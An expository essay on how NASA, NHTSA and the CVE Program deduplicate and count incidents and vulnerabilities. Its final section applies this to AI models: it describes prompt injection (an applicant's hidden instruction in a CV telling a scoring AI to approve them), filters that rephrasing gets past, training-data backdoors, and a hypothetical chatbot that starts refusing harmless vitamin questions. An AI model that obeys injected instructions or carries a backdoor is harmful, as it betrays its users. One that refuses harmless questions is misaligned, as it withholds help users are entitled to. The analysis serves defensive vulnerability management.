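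This no longer works when crews differ in size. Suppose 1,000 of the flights have two pilots and 10 events, while the other 1,000 have three pilots and 40 events. The true rate is still 2.5 per 100, but the pilots now report (2 × 10) + (3 × 40) = 140 events on (2 × 1,000) + (3 × 1,000) = 5,000 legs. That gives 2.8 per 100, because flights with three pilots have too much weight. Counting each answer from a two-pilot flight as a half and each answer from a three-pilot flight as a third corrects this and restores 50 events on 2,000 flights.

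The National Academies describe this correction, but the information it requires does not appear to exist for NAOMS. The problem was probably not negligible, because the survey also over-represented wide-body aircraft, which often carry extra pilots on long flights. The committee had only a redacted version of the data, with dates grouped into years. It recommended against using that version to identify trends across the aviation system.

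### Several reports of one car crash

On 29 June 2021, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), served 108 companies with a Standing General Order requiring them to report crashes of automated vehicles, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under the conditions they are designed for, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. A company must report a crash that meets the order's criteria if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

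NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. An automated vehicle can be involved without touching anything. If a robotaxi brakes suddenly and the van behind it swerves into a lamp post, the robotaxi counts as involved if its braking contributed to the crash or someone alleges that it did. Companies must report such allegations before verifying them, so the data can include crashes that did not happen as described.

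Under the original order, each company had to file its own reports. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021), which represents carmakers, gave NHTSA the example of a car with a camera, a radar and processors from three different suppliers. If the car crashed with Level 2 assistance on, the carmaker and all three suppliers might have to file. For more serious crashes, each company had to file an initial report within a day and an update within ten days, so one crash could produce eight submissions, plus further updates if new information emerged.

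NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where the agency publishes the data, explains how to match these submissions to a single crash. Each company's report of a crash has a Report ID, which stays the same when the company updates the report, and a version number, which changes. NHTSA uses information in the reports to generate a Same Incident ID, which should be identical for all reports of one crash. If a field such as the vehicle identification number is missing or wrong, the Same Incident ID may also be missing or wrong, and it can differ between versions of one report. The table shows how this might work for an invented crash under the original rules.

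| Filed by | Report ID | Version | Same Incident ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmaker, first report | 101 | 1 | X |
| Carmaker, update | 101 | 2 | X |
| Radar supplier | 202 | 1 | X |
| Camera supplier, with a mistyped vehicle number | 303 | 1 | Y |

Counting rows here gives four crashes, counting Report IDs gives three, and counting Same Incident IDs gives two, although there was only one crash. NHTSA acknowledges that its charts may contain duplicates where it lacks the information to match reports.

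Outsiders can do little to check the matches because the public files omit the last six characters of the vehicle identification number and the day of the crash. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, the guide to the older data, says the agency may also black out the address. NHTSA still has the complete reports, so unlike NASA, it can correct a match years later.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation predicted that duplicates would at least double the number of filings. NHTSA expected 3,400 Level 2 crashes a year, and the alliance calculated that these would produce at least 6,800 reports because "most" crashes would involve the carmaker and one or more suppliers. If most but not all crashes produced multiple reports, some would have to produce three or more to reach that total. For example, if four in five crashes produced two reports and the rest produced one, the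 total would be 6,120. The estimate was a forecast by companies that wanted less paperwork, made only a few months after reporting began. It is good evidence that the rules allowed extensive duplication, but not of how much occurred.

### Fewer reports of the same crash

In April 2023, NHTSA amended the order a second time so that a company no longer had to report a crash it had learned about solely from another company's report (Ballard Spahr, 2023). Without that exception, a carmaker's published report might have obliged a supplier to file a duplicate. NHTSA also added a field in which a company could name others that should be reporting the same crash.

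The third amendment, in force since 16 June 2025, went much further. When several companies are responsible for a vehicle or its equipment, only one of them needs to report a crash, unless another has "materially different information". NHTSA encourages a company that knows it is filing a second report to include the first report's Report ID, which makes the two much easier to match.

Under the same amendment, companies now generally have to report a minor crash of a vehicle under automated control only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. They must still report crashes with less damage if no other vehicle was involved or if the automated vehicle struck something. For example, if a driver bumped a robotaxi stopped at a traffic light and left a $400 dent, the company had to report it in 2024 but no longer does. A fall in reports after June 2025 therefore doesn't necessarily mean there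 were fewer crashes.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a May notice, estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down 39 per cent from 31,319. Ending duplicate reports accounts for only part of the reduction. NHTSA attributes 5,639 hours of it to tasks it abolished, and it also expects companies to work faster after five years of practice. The change also helps people who count crashes, because each unnecessary report is another that they might fail to merge with others about the same crash.

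NHTSA gives up corroboration. Under the old rules, if a carmaker reported that its car had braked before a crash, the radar supplier's report might have confirmed it. Now the supplier doesn't need to file if it agrees with the carmaker or if it knows nothing beyond what the carmaker reported. If the supplier doesn't file, NHTSA can't tell whether it agrees or just has no further information.

A supplier may also have trouble telling whether its information is materially different. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the narrative part of a report confidential, so the public version might omit what the supplier needs to compare with its own data. The supplier would then have to ask the carmaker, even though its data may contradict the carmaker's account.

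The remaining duplicates may be harder to match than the old ones. Companies file second reports mainly when their information differs from the first report, so the pairs NHTSA now has to match mostly disagree about something. If they disagree about the vehicle number, the Same Incident ID may fail to link them, so it is more important that companies cite each other's Report IDs.

Overlapping reports can also help estimate how many crashes nobody reported. Suppose carmakers report 80 crashes of a certain kind, suppliers report 60, and 48 appear on both lists. The carmakers reported 48 of the suppliers' 60 crashes, or 80 per cent. If they reported the same share of all crashes, there were 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100 in total. The two lists together contain 80 + 60 − 48 = 92, so about eight are missing. This works only if the two groups learn about crashes independently, which is doubtful for suppliers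 that hear about them from the carmaker. But nobody can make this estimate under the present rule, because a crash missing from the suppliers' list may be one they knew about and were allowed to leave out.

NHTSA has reasons to accept these losses. In its 2026 notice, the agency describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects, not a way to compare companies, and it doesn't collect the mileage a fair comparison would need. It checks the reports against police records, news stories and consumer complaints, and can demand more information when a crash looks serious. One prompt report and the power to ask follow-up questions are probably more useful for deciding which crashes to investigate than four reports that repeat each other. NHTSA kept the order unchanged after considering public comments, though it plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

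Those permanent rules could recover some of the corroboration with little extra work. NHTSA allows two hours for a full report. A supplier could instead send one line that gives the Report ID of the carmaker's report and says whether the supplier agrees, disagrees or has no data of its own. The reports would still be easy to match, and NHTSA would know who had checked the carmaker's account.

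## How CVE decides between one vulnerability and several

Unlike NASA and NHTSA, which match reports to count events, the CVE Program counts flaws, no matter how many break-ins each one has allowed. The organisations that assign CVE IDs, CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), must therefore decide which flaws are the same. There were 458 CNAs in mid-2025, according to *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026), and 543 by 26 August 2026, according to *Never Emitted* (2026).

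Since 25 August 2026, they have all worked under version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's operational rules. In these rules, "must" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, and "may" an option. Most of the counting rules are only recommendations.

### The test of separate fixes

CVE's rules define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability (roughly, to read, alter or block something they shouldn't). The definition also covers conditions that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. Since one vulnerability can contain several weaknesses, counting a programmer's mistakes doesn't necessarily give the number of vulnerabilities.

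CNAs separate vulnerabilities mainly by asking whether they are "independently fixable". Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* (2020), two vulnerabilities should have separate IDs if one "can be fixed without fixing the other". Suppose a payroll program has a login page that accepts an empty password and a salary page that lets any employee see everyone's pay. Programmers could fix either page without changing the other, so the program has two vulnerabilities.

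Vulnerabilities can count separately even if the maker repairs them together. MITRE, the non-profit that acts as the programme's secretariat, made this explicit in its older *CVE Counting Rules*, which required only that a separate fix be possible. A maker therefore can't turn five vulnerabilities into one by releasing all five repairs in the same update.

The test is harder to apply when one mistake leads to another. The rules give the example of a buffer overflow that occurs only when an integer overflow occurs. A program might calculate how much memory a picture needs. For a huge picture, the result is too big for the space that stores it and wraps round to a small number, which is the integer overflow. The program then sets aside too little memory and writes the picture past the end of it, which is the buffer overflow. The two overflows should have one ID, even though the buffer overflow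 seems fixable on its own, by adding a check just before the program writes the picture. The miscalculation would remain after that fix, but it would no longer be useful to an attacker, and CNAs should not treat a condition without a security impact as a vulnerability.

The 2020 edition banned a separate ID for any vulnerability that depended on another. The current edition bans separate IDs only for vulnerabilities that are "fully interdependent". It recommends a single ID when only one vulnerability depends on the other, as in the picture program.

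The rules don't come as a sequence of steps, but a CNA could apply them in this order:

1. Decide whether each issue is a vulnerability at all. If the product's maker has determined that it is, other CNAs should agree.
2. If one issue in a product arises only because of another, treat the two as one.
3. Otherwise, ask whether each issue could be fixed alone. If so, assign an ID to each. If not, or if this is unclear, assign one ID.
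4. If several products have the issue, ask whether they share the vulnerable code. If so, assign one ID for all of them. If not, or if this is unclear, assign an ID to each product.
5. If products are vulnerable because they use another product's functions or follow its specification, ask whether they could have done so securely. If so, or if this is unclear, assign an ID to each known vulnerable implementation. If there is no secure way, assign one ID.
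6. If the issue is what remains after an incomplete fix, choose between a new ID and the old one.

The fifth step applies to strcpy, a function that copies text without checking whether it fits into the space provided. Programmers are expected to check this themselves. *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), a paper by HSSEDI, a research institute working for the US Department of Homeland Security, uses strcpy to show how much the number of IDs depends on who is responsible for preventing the error. Since strcpy can be used safely, each program that uses it unsafely gets its own ID.

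### Why doubt can mean one ID or several

A CNA should assign one ID if it can't tell whether two issues are independently fixable, but two if it can't tell whether two products share vulnerable code. The rules include no reason for the different defaults, though a mistake has different consequences in each case.

Suppose a CNA wrongly gives one ID to two vulnerabilities in the payroll program. The maker's programmers still know what they have fixed, and customers who install the latest version usually get both fixes. A single ID also saves security teams from tracking two records that may need only one fix. The main danger is that the maker fixes one vulnerability in March and the other in June, and customers who updated in March think they are safe.

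Suppose a CNA wrongly gives one ID to similar vulnerabilities in two companies' unrelated payroll programs. When the first company publishes its fix, the second company's customers may assume they are protected too, although the fix doesn't work on their program. Separate IDs make it clear that each company must fix its own vulnerability.

Separate IDs create duplicates when the products do share code. HSSEDI warned that security teams would waste effort on vulnerabilities they had already dealt with, and would have more work when CNAs later merged the IDs. It also pointed out that, even with separate IDs, users of a third product containing the same code may never learn that they are vulnerable if nobody looks for shared code. HSSEDI expected CVE's analysts to miss about six such links a year and considered the risk low.

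Both defaults also save time, which was HSSEDI's main concern. It estimated that CNAs would process requests about 10 per cent faster if they stopped investigating the exact type of each vulnerability, and up to 2 per cent faster if they stopped researching shared code.

### Three cases

Suppose forty products contain the same free image-decoding library, and the library has a flaw. Each maker has to release its own update, so the flaw could be fixed in one product but not the other 39. The separate-fix test alone would produce forty IDs, but the rule on shared code overrides it, and the CNA must not assign more than one. If a product maker discovers the flaw, and both it and the library's maker are CNAs, it must notify the library's maker and give it the first chance to assign the ID. A product maker that later installs the corrected library must not treat the update as a new vulnerability,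 and its security notice should cite the library's ID.

Now suppose that only 37 of the products are known to contain the library. One maker wrote its own decoder and made the same mistake, and two makers won't reveal what code they use. The CNAs should now assign four IDs, one for the library, one for the separately written decoder, and one for each of the two makers that won't reveal their code. If those two makers later confirm that they use the library, the CNAs can merge their IDs with the library's, which leaves two IDs even though no software has changed.

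Two companies each write a password-reset page, and both pages send out links that never expire. Neither company has seen the other's code, so the pages should have separate IDs, even if both records cite the same entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of types of weakness. The 2020 edition required separate IDs in this case. Different developers often make the same mistake. MITRE's *CVE Abstraction Content Decisions* (2005) mentions more than twenty file-transfer servers that had buffer overflows in their handling of user names.

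The answer could change if both companies had followed a published standard for password resets. If the standard allows links to expire, each company could have followed it safely, so each page must have its own ID. If the standard requires links that never expire, both pages must share one ID.

The answer is less clear if both companies adapted the same ten lines from an online tutorial, because the rules don't specify how much code two products must have in common. HSSEDI similarly asked how much a product has to change before it counts as a different codebase. If the CNA remains unsure, it should assign two IDs.

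When a patch fixes only part of a vulnerability, the CNA may give the remaining part a new ID or keep the old one. For example, a file-sharing program might let outsiders open private folders by writing the folder's address in either of two unusual ways, and its developers might block one in version 2 but miss the other.

The failed patch is good evidence that the two halves are independently fixable, because the maker fixed one without the other. A new ID is probably also safer for customers who installed version 2 and crossed the old ID off their lists, since they might not notice a change to the old record. Keeping the old ID puts the whole history in one place, which may be better if the maker finds the mistake before many people have installed the patch.

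This case also shows a limit of the test. Programmers can partly fix almost any flaw by blocking some attacks and not others, so two people can agree about every line of code but disagree about the number of vulnerabilities because they have different ideas of a complete fix. Davidson made the same point about events, which we can't count until we choose what sort of event to count.

### Discretion and corrections

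The CVE Program explicitly lets each CNA decide what "independently fixable" means and how many vulnerabilities to count. CNAs should consult others about unusual decisions and explain complicated ones when that would be useful.

The CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the product's maker, gets the first opportunity to assign an ID. If the vulnerability is already public and the maker refuses or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether there is a vulnerability and, if so, direct another CNA to assign an ID. Makers therefore often decide how many vulnerabilities to count in their own products. A company that wants a short list could interpret "independently fixable" narrowly, and a critic might find it hard to prove that the company broke a rule, because separate IDs are only a recommendation.

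Anyone may dispute whether a vulnerability exists, how a CNA assigned its ID or what the record contains. CNAs should try to settle the matter with the people involved before starting the formal procedure. If a CNA marks a record as disputed, it must include an explanation, and the record stays in use. CNAs may also reject a published record, which takes it out of use, if they determine, for example, that there was no vulnerability or that another ID already covers it. The rejected ID remains visible in the list so that anyone who finds it in an old document can see that it is no longer valid.

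When CNAs merge two IDs, they must reject the redundant one. Under the current rules, they choose which ID to keep by considering when each was published and how widely people use it. MITRE's *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, an older procedure, set a strict order of preference. CNAs kept the ID that people cited most, using a search engine for a rough estimate. If the IDs tied, they kept the one used by the most authoritative source, with the product's maker ranking above coordinators and researchers. If the IDs were still tied, they kept the one that had been public longest, and then the one with the lowest number.

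To split an ID under the same procedure, CNAs kept the original ID for the vulnerability that people most often associated with it. If no vulnerability clearly met that test, the most severe one kept the ID. The others received new IDs, and notes linked all the records.

MITRE handled partly overlapping records differently. Suppose one ID covered a vulnerability in versions 1 to 3 of a program, and another covered the same vulnerability in versions 3 to 5. If the first ID was better known, MITRE would limit the second to versions 4 and 5 and add a note to each record. This removed the overlap, but the vulnerability still had two IDs, so anyone counting IDs would count it twice.

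### From bug types back to fixes

CVE's editorial board began arguing about how to count vulnerabilities when the list was new. In July 1999 the main choice was between "Same Codebase", which depended on whether flaws came from the same code, and "Same Attack", which MITRE's staff preferred because it was simpler. The staff also doubted that anyone could accurately tell whether two codebases were different. According to MITRE's *FINAL CONTENT DECISION* (1999), eight board members supported Same Codebase, five of them strongly. Nobody outside MITRE strongly supported Same Attack, so MITRE accepted Same Codebase.

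Rules from the CVE Program (1999) separated vulnerabilities in the same program if they needed different changes to the source code. CVE later replaced this fix-based test. By 2005, two bugs in a product shared an ID if they were of the same type and affected the same versions, and otherwise had separate IDs.

MITRE illustrated the choice with a program that has five bugs. Version 1 has buffer overflows in its handling of inputs X and Y, and it lets an attacker send commands to its database through X. Version 2 lets an attacker do the same through Y and has a buffer overflow in its handling of input Z. An analyst could reasonably assign anywhere from one to five CVE IDs.

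| What the analyst separates | Number of IDs |
|---|---|
| Nothing, if one public report describes all five bugs | 1 |
| Types of bug | 2 |
| Versions | 2 |
| Inputs | 3 |
| Types and versions together, CVE's rule in 2005 | 4 |
| Every bug | 5 |

The present test would probably give five IDs, because programmers could most likely fix each bug separately. The two counts can differ by much more than one. A single ID from 2004, CVE-2004-0737, covers a flaw in eleven inputs of Php-Nuke, a website program. The present rules could give up to eleven IDs, or still only one if no input could be fixed without the others.

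Guidance from the CVE Program (2014) still relied on the older approach. HSSEDI proposed replacing it in March 2016 because security experts had never agreed on how to define a vulnerability type. Some classified vulnerabilities by cause, others by impact or method of attack, and working out the exact type took a lot of research. HSSEDI thought types had made sense when people knew little about writing secure software. Analysts could then attribute many buffer overflows to one failure: the developer hadn't considered that an input might be too long. By 2016, analysts often saw a buffer overflow as the final result of some unrelated coding error.

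The proposal also reversed the default for unclear cases. Under the old procedure, analysts who couldn't establish how reported vulnerabilities were connected gave each one its own ID. HSSEDI suggested assigning a single ID when it was unclear whether the vulnerabilities could be fixed independently. MITRE's counting rules included both the new test and the new default by January 2018.

In 2020 those rules forbade a CNA to use one ID for several independently fixable vulnerabilities, but they now only advise against it. The counting rules are the same in the CVE Program's May 2025 edition and the current one, but the current edition does more to prevent duplicates by advising CNAs to look out for requests that people have sent to several CNAs about the same vulnerability.

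CNAs must not apply rule changes retroactively to IDs they have already assigned or records they have already published. This protects anyone who has used an ID in a contract, repair log or security tool, because a new edition of the rules can't change what the ID refers to. The Php-Nuke record, for example, remains valid even though CNAs would count its eleven inputs differently today. CNAs may still merge or split IDs as new information becomes available. Because the list contains records made under several different tests, yearly totals are harder to compare.

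### How consistent are the assignments?

HSSEDI wrote that analysts and CNAs should all count vulnerabilities the same way, because the list would otherwise lose much of its value. There is some evidence that they don't, most of it indirect.

The most direct example comes from *Generating Informative CVE Description From ExploitDB Posts by Extractive Summarization* (2021). The researchers took 60 publicly known exploits (programs or instructions for using a vulnerability) that had no CVE IDs. Their software wrote a description of each from online posts, and they made minor grammar corrections before asking MITRE for IDs. By the time they submitted their paper, MITRE had answered 19 requests and approved five. It refused one request even though a record with exactly the same content appeared in the CVE list. The researchers concluded that "the CVE request process is still a mystery for us".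 Someone else may have requested an ID for the same vulnerability first, in which case MITRE was right not to assign a second one. But the researchers also complained that MITRE had accepted many vulnerabilities similar to one it refused.

*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* found that a single CNA may give different severity scores to vulnerabilities with the same description. The study concerns severity, but counting may be no more consistent, because CNAs calculate severity scores with a published formula but have no formula for deciding what is independently fixable.

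Academic researchers have a reason to want more CVE IDs, because they often cite them as proof that their work matters. *Confusing Value with Enumeration* (Schloegel, Klischies and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,803 CVEs claimed in academic papers over five years. About 613 of them (34 per cent) either had no public confirmation or were disputed by the software's maintainers. The study also surveyed 103 academic authors and reviewers, who said they preferred papers to report CVE numbers. So researchers may push the count up while makers try to keep it down, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

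None of these studies measures how often two IDs refer to the same vulnerability, or how often one ID covers two vulnerabilities. To measure that, someone would have to examine the code behind a large sample of records and reapply the separate-fix test, ideally with several experts working independently to see how often they agreed.

### Aliases and related vulnerabilities

Other databases assign their own identifiers, so one vulnerability can have several names even if it has only one CVE ID. *Vexed by VEX tools* (2025) compares tools that scan containers, which are packages holding a program and the other software it needs. Two scanners' results can appear to differ only because the scanners take names from different databases. The OSV database links GitHub's identifiers to CVE IDs, but those of another company, Snyk, had no direct mapping to CVE.

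OSV publishes records in a format that several databases use. An early version of the format, OSV's *Open Source Vulnerability format*, has two fields that link records. "Aliases" lists the names of the same vulnerability in other databases. "Related" lists closely connected but different vulnerabilities, such as the same problem in software for another programming language.

This distinction matters because if A is the same vulnerability as B, and B is the same as C, then A must be the same as C. Suppose an Ubuntu security notice fixes vulnerabilities A and B in one update, and a database lists both as aliases of the notice. Software that follows the links would treat A and B as one vulnerability. OpenSSF, the foundation that maintains the format, notes in its release notes, *Releases*, that it clarified why aliases should not be used for such bundles.

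"Related" was also a poor description of these notices, because it doesn't tell the reader that one record describes a repair for the vulnerability in another. OSV therefore added a third field, "upstream", in late 2024. *Supporting the upstream field in OSV* (Lowe and Gong, 2025) explains that Linux suppliers adapt repairs to their own versions, so the repair for one CVE can differ considerably between suppliers. The new field points from a supplier's notice to the vulnerabilities it addresses, without implying that the notice is identical to any of them.

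OSV's scanner uses these links to shorten its results. If an Ubuntu notice announces fixes for three vulnerabilities, a scanner might return seven results: three CVE records, three entries from Ubuntu's tracker and the notice itself. OSV's scanner now shows only the notice and groups the other six under it. This helps someone who only needs to install one update, but the number of results doesn't match the number of vulnerabilities either before or after grouping.

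Databases also disagree about which records are aliases. The maintainers of the Go programming language's vulnerability database found many missing aliases by consulting OSV. In their note on the change, Go's *data/reports*, they write that OSV sometimes treats two IDs as aliases when they would call them only related, and that they separated the two as best they could. The documentation for Dependency-Track, a tool for tracking software components, also warns that alias fields sometimes include vulnerabilities that are merely related.

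Sometimes two databases count flaws differently because their rules differ, and neither is wrong. If a forum's thread page and profile page have the same flaw in inputs with the same name, VulDB creates an entry for each page. Under CVE's 2005 rules, the two flaws would have shared one ID if they affected the same versions. Each VulDB entry would then describe only part of what the CVE ID covers, so it would be wrong to call either entry an alias of that ID.

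When software merges records automatically, a single wrong alias can affect many of them. If one vulnerability has four records in various databases and another has five, one false link between the two groups can make all nine records count as one vulnerability.

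## When two flaws in AI models are the same flaw

CVE's separate-fix test works on an AI product as long as the flaw is in ordinary code, such as a chatbot's login page. The test is harder to apply to the model itself, which consists of weights, often many billions of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the model gives the kind of answers its developer wants. Developers don't write them one by one, and nobody can find a mistake by reading through them.

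Under the CVE Program's current rules, CNAs must not assign or refuse an ID solely because of the type of technology, and the rules list AI as an example. A CNA therefore can't refuse an ID just because a flaw is in a model, but it may still conclude that the flaw isn't a vulnerability or find that it can't tell how many flaws there are.

### What counting by fixes assumes

Anyone who counts flaws by their fixes assumes that a flaw has a location, that a fix can remove it without removing others, and that a test can confirm it is gone.

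The flaw behind the gift card rule that the furniture shop's chatbot made up is harder to locate than the shop's outdated refund page, because the model produced that rule with much the same weights that it uses to state the opening hours correctly. Researchers can sometimes trace a behaviour to a small part of a model, but many behaviours depend on weights scattered throughout it.

People can apply CVE's test without locating a flaw, because the test depends on what they can fix. If engineers could reliably stop a model from inventing refund rules while it still invented delivery charges, they would have shown that the model had two flaws.

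Whether one flaw can be removed without the other is a more serious difficulty. Suppose a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in 10 per cent of conversations about painkillers and reveals another patient's details in 10 per cent of conversations about appointments. Its maker retrains it on examples of correct doses. It now recommends a dangerous dose in 0.1 per cent of painkiller conversations and reveals another patient's details in 4 per cent of appointment conversations. It has also started refusing harmless questions about vitamins.

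The number of flaws depends on how low a failure rate must be to count as "fixed", and CVE's rules don't set a threshold. If the rate must be below 1 per cent, the maker has fixed the doses but not the leak, so there were two flaws. If it must be below 5 per cent, one round of retraining fixed both, and nobody knows whether either could have been fixed alone, so CVE's default for unclear cases gives them a single ID.

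The test can also split flaws too finely. A determined engineer could train the chatbot to give safe doses in English but not in Welsh, so one tendency to recommend dangerous doses would count as a separate flaw in each language. A cautious CNA might instead group too much together. CVE's rules advise it to lean towards assigning an ID when it can't decide whether something is a vulnerability. With a model, it would often also be unsure whether two behaviours can be fixed separately, so a single ID could gradually come to cover every bad behaviour the model has.

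A programmer who repairs ordinary code can confirm the fix by rerunning the attack and reading the changed lines to see why the attack now fails. The chatbot's maker can only ask the chatbot questions and look at the answers. If the maker adds a filter that blocks any request containing "double dose", a user who asks about "twice the usual amount" will still get through.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against relying on such filters because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. The warning is about attacks on models, but innocent users rephrase things too. If each wording that a filter could block counted as a separate flaw, there would be endless flaws. It makes more sense to treat a filter as a way to block some of the inputs that trigger a flaw than as a fix for the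 flaw itself.

CVE's rules mostly support this. CNAs should not normally count a way to bypass an inherently imperfect detection method as a vulnerability. They may do so if the method is "fundamentally ineffective", and someone could well argue that a list of banned phrases is. But the ID would then be for the flaw in the filter, and the model behaviour behind the filter would still not be counted.

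### Giving the ID to the application

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* avoids most of these difficulties by keeping models out of the CVE list. NVIDIA argues that CVE IDs are for discrete, fixable weaknesses, whereas most attacks on models exploit normal behaviour that any model would show. Before assigning an ID to a model, it would ask whether the model had failed at its intended function in a way that violates security, and whether the problem was unique to that model. It expects both answers to be no in almost every case.

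CVE's rules don't require a vulnerability to be unique or to have a fix, so NVIDIA's conditions are stricter than CVE's. NVIDIA's practical point is stronger. A security team can't act on an ID that records only that a certain model can be tricked, because every other model the team might use instead can be tricked too.

NVIDIA allows one possible exception. An attacker who tampers with training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. NVIDIA accepts that an ID may be useful here because the poisoned weights are a particular file that people can track. The flaw can be traced to that file, though not to a specific place in it, and users can fix it by replacing the file.

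The CVE Program's AI working group seems to be heading in a similar direction. It had drafted guidance on when flaws in AI systems should receive IDs, and according to the CVE Board's minutes (2025), it emphasised that most issues arise in applications, not in models.

A flaw in Kiro Web, Amazon's online programming tool, could let an outsider run commands in a customer's workspace. The danger arose when the tool mishandled certain text while running particular models, and Amazon's description names five of them, from four developers. Amazon, which can assign CVE IDs as a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), gave one ID to Kiro Web in November 2026 and none to the models. Counting a flaw for each named model would have given at least five. The Common Weakness Enumeration, which catalogues types of weakness, lists the CVE record under *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. Amazon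 dealt with the flaw without any action from customers.

### Counting prompt injection

Prompt injection happens when a system follows instructions hidden in the material it reads. In David C's example, a recruiter uses an AI system to score CVs, and one applicant has hidden an instruction in their CV to approve them for interview.

Security specialists often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the commands and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C explains that a language model has no such separation. It receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

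Under CVE's rule on shared specifications, the number of IDs depends on whether the shared functionality can be used securely. Suppose forty email assistants use models from five developers, and all forty will follow instructions hidden in a stranger's email. If there is a secure way to use a language model in an email assistant, each assistant's maker has failed to use it, and there should be forty IDs. If there isn't, the flaw is in the functionality they rely on. There should then be five IDs if each developer's model counts as separate functionality, or one if reading text with a language model counts as the same functionality in every case. If the CNAs are unsure whether a secure way exists, they should assign forty.

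Whether a safeguard exists depends on what the assistant does. David C recommends using ordinary code outside the model to limit what a system can do, and endorses a principle from an online discussion, that while a model is reading someone's text, it should have no more power than that person has. Under this principle, an assistant could summarise a stranger's email but could not forward the user's files. A hidden instruction in the email might still distort the summary, but it couldn't make the assistant steal anything.

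The same precaution doesn't protect the recruiter, because the applicant wants only a high score, which the system must be able to give. David C says that systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of language models. So it seems possible to build the email assistant securely, at least against theft, but perhaps not a system in which a model alone decides who gets an interview. A CNA would be asking too broad a question if it asked whether language models in general can be used securely.

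Separate IDs are usually more useful for products like the email assistants, for the same reason they are for the two companies' payroll programs. A single ID for all forty might stay open for as long as anyone uses language models.

In practice, CNAs have assigned separate IDs. In December 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported that security researcher Ari Marzouk had found more than 30 vulnerabilities in AI programming tools, including Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot. The attacks combined prompt injection with the tools' legitimate features, and several general attack patterns worked on every AI tool Marzouk tested. By then, 24 of the vulnerabilities had CVE IDs. Someone counting weaknesses might have listed only prompt injection and a few features that relied too heavily on the model, but each company still had to change its own tool.

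A dispute over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting AI models to other software, depends even more directly on whether there is a secure way to use it. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* attributes more than ten CVE IDs in other organisations' products to a single design choice in how MCP starts programs. According to OX Security, Anthropic confirmed that the behaviour was intentional, called it a secure default and declined to change the protocol. Anthropic held that developers are responsible for checking the input they pass to it.

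If Anthropic is right, MCP is like strcpy, a text-copying function that programmers can use safely if they take care, and separate IDs are correct. If no developer could reasonably use that part of MCP safely, the protocol should get a single ID. Both parties have something to gain. Separate IDs attribute the flaws to other companies' products instead of Anthropic's, and OX Security sells a tool that looks for the risky configurations. The rule depends on whether safe use is possible, not on who could fix the problem most easily, so the possibility that one change to MCP might have protected everyone doesn't settle the matter.

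Counting the records of one weakness type doesn't reliably show how common prompt injection is. In early December 2026, the Common Weakness Enumeration page for CWE-1427, the type for language-model prompts, listed 32 CVE records. One of them describes a flaw in how the IBM i operating system finds program libraries and doesn't mention a language model. Somebody may have meant to file it under CWE-427, which covers programs that search for files in unsafe places, and typed an extra digit. According to the page, another type may suit attacks hidden in third-party material, so some prompt injections are probably filed elsewhere.

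### Which model failed

We also need to know how two models are related before we can decide whether they have the same flaw. We can start with CVE's rule on shared code if we treat weights as code. The table shows how the rule applies to two models that fail in the same way.

| The two models | What they share | Number of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| One model inside two companies' products | All the weights | One |
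| A model and a descendant that someone has trained further | Much of what the original learned | Probably one, if the original failed first |
| An old version and a newly trained one with the same name | The name, and perhaps some training data | Probably two |
| Two developers' models | Perhaps some public training data | Two |

A shared name is poor evidence that two people used the same model. Suppose a researcher reports on Monday that a model invents court cases, the developer replaces the model on Wednesday but keeps the name, and another researcher reports invented cases on Friday. If the developer matches reports by name, it will merge the two and may not notice that the problem persisted after it replaced all the weights.

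For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. Developers told them that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, and how and where the person accessed it. The same model may behave differently on the developer's website and inside another company's programming tool. Yet most of the reporting systems ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box. Users of an online service often can't see which version they are using, so some couldn't report it even if asked.

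Descendants are common because many developers let others download their models and fine-tune them, which means training them further for a particular job. Suppose a hospital and a bank each fine-tune the same downloaded model, and both versions respond to a backdoor that was already in the original. The closest parallel is the image library inside forty products, which had one flaw and one ID. But a product maker can usually swap in the corrected library, while the hospital has to obtain a corrected model and repeat its fine-tuning, or try to train the backdoor out of the version it has. Neither fix removes the backdoor from the bank's version.

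Testing the original model can help show whether the flaw was inherited. If the original also responds to the trigger, inheritance is the likely explanation. If it doesn't, the hospital and the bank may have added similar flaws separately, or both may have trained on the same poisoned examples. The original's record could describe an inherited flaw, and each descendant's record could link to that record, much as a Linux supplier's notice in OSV links to the vulnerability it repairs. Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data to future work.

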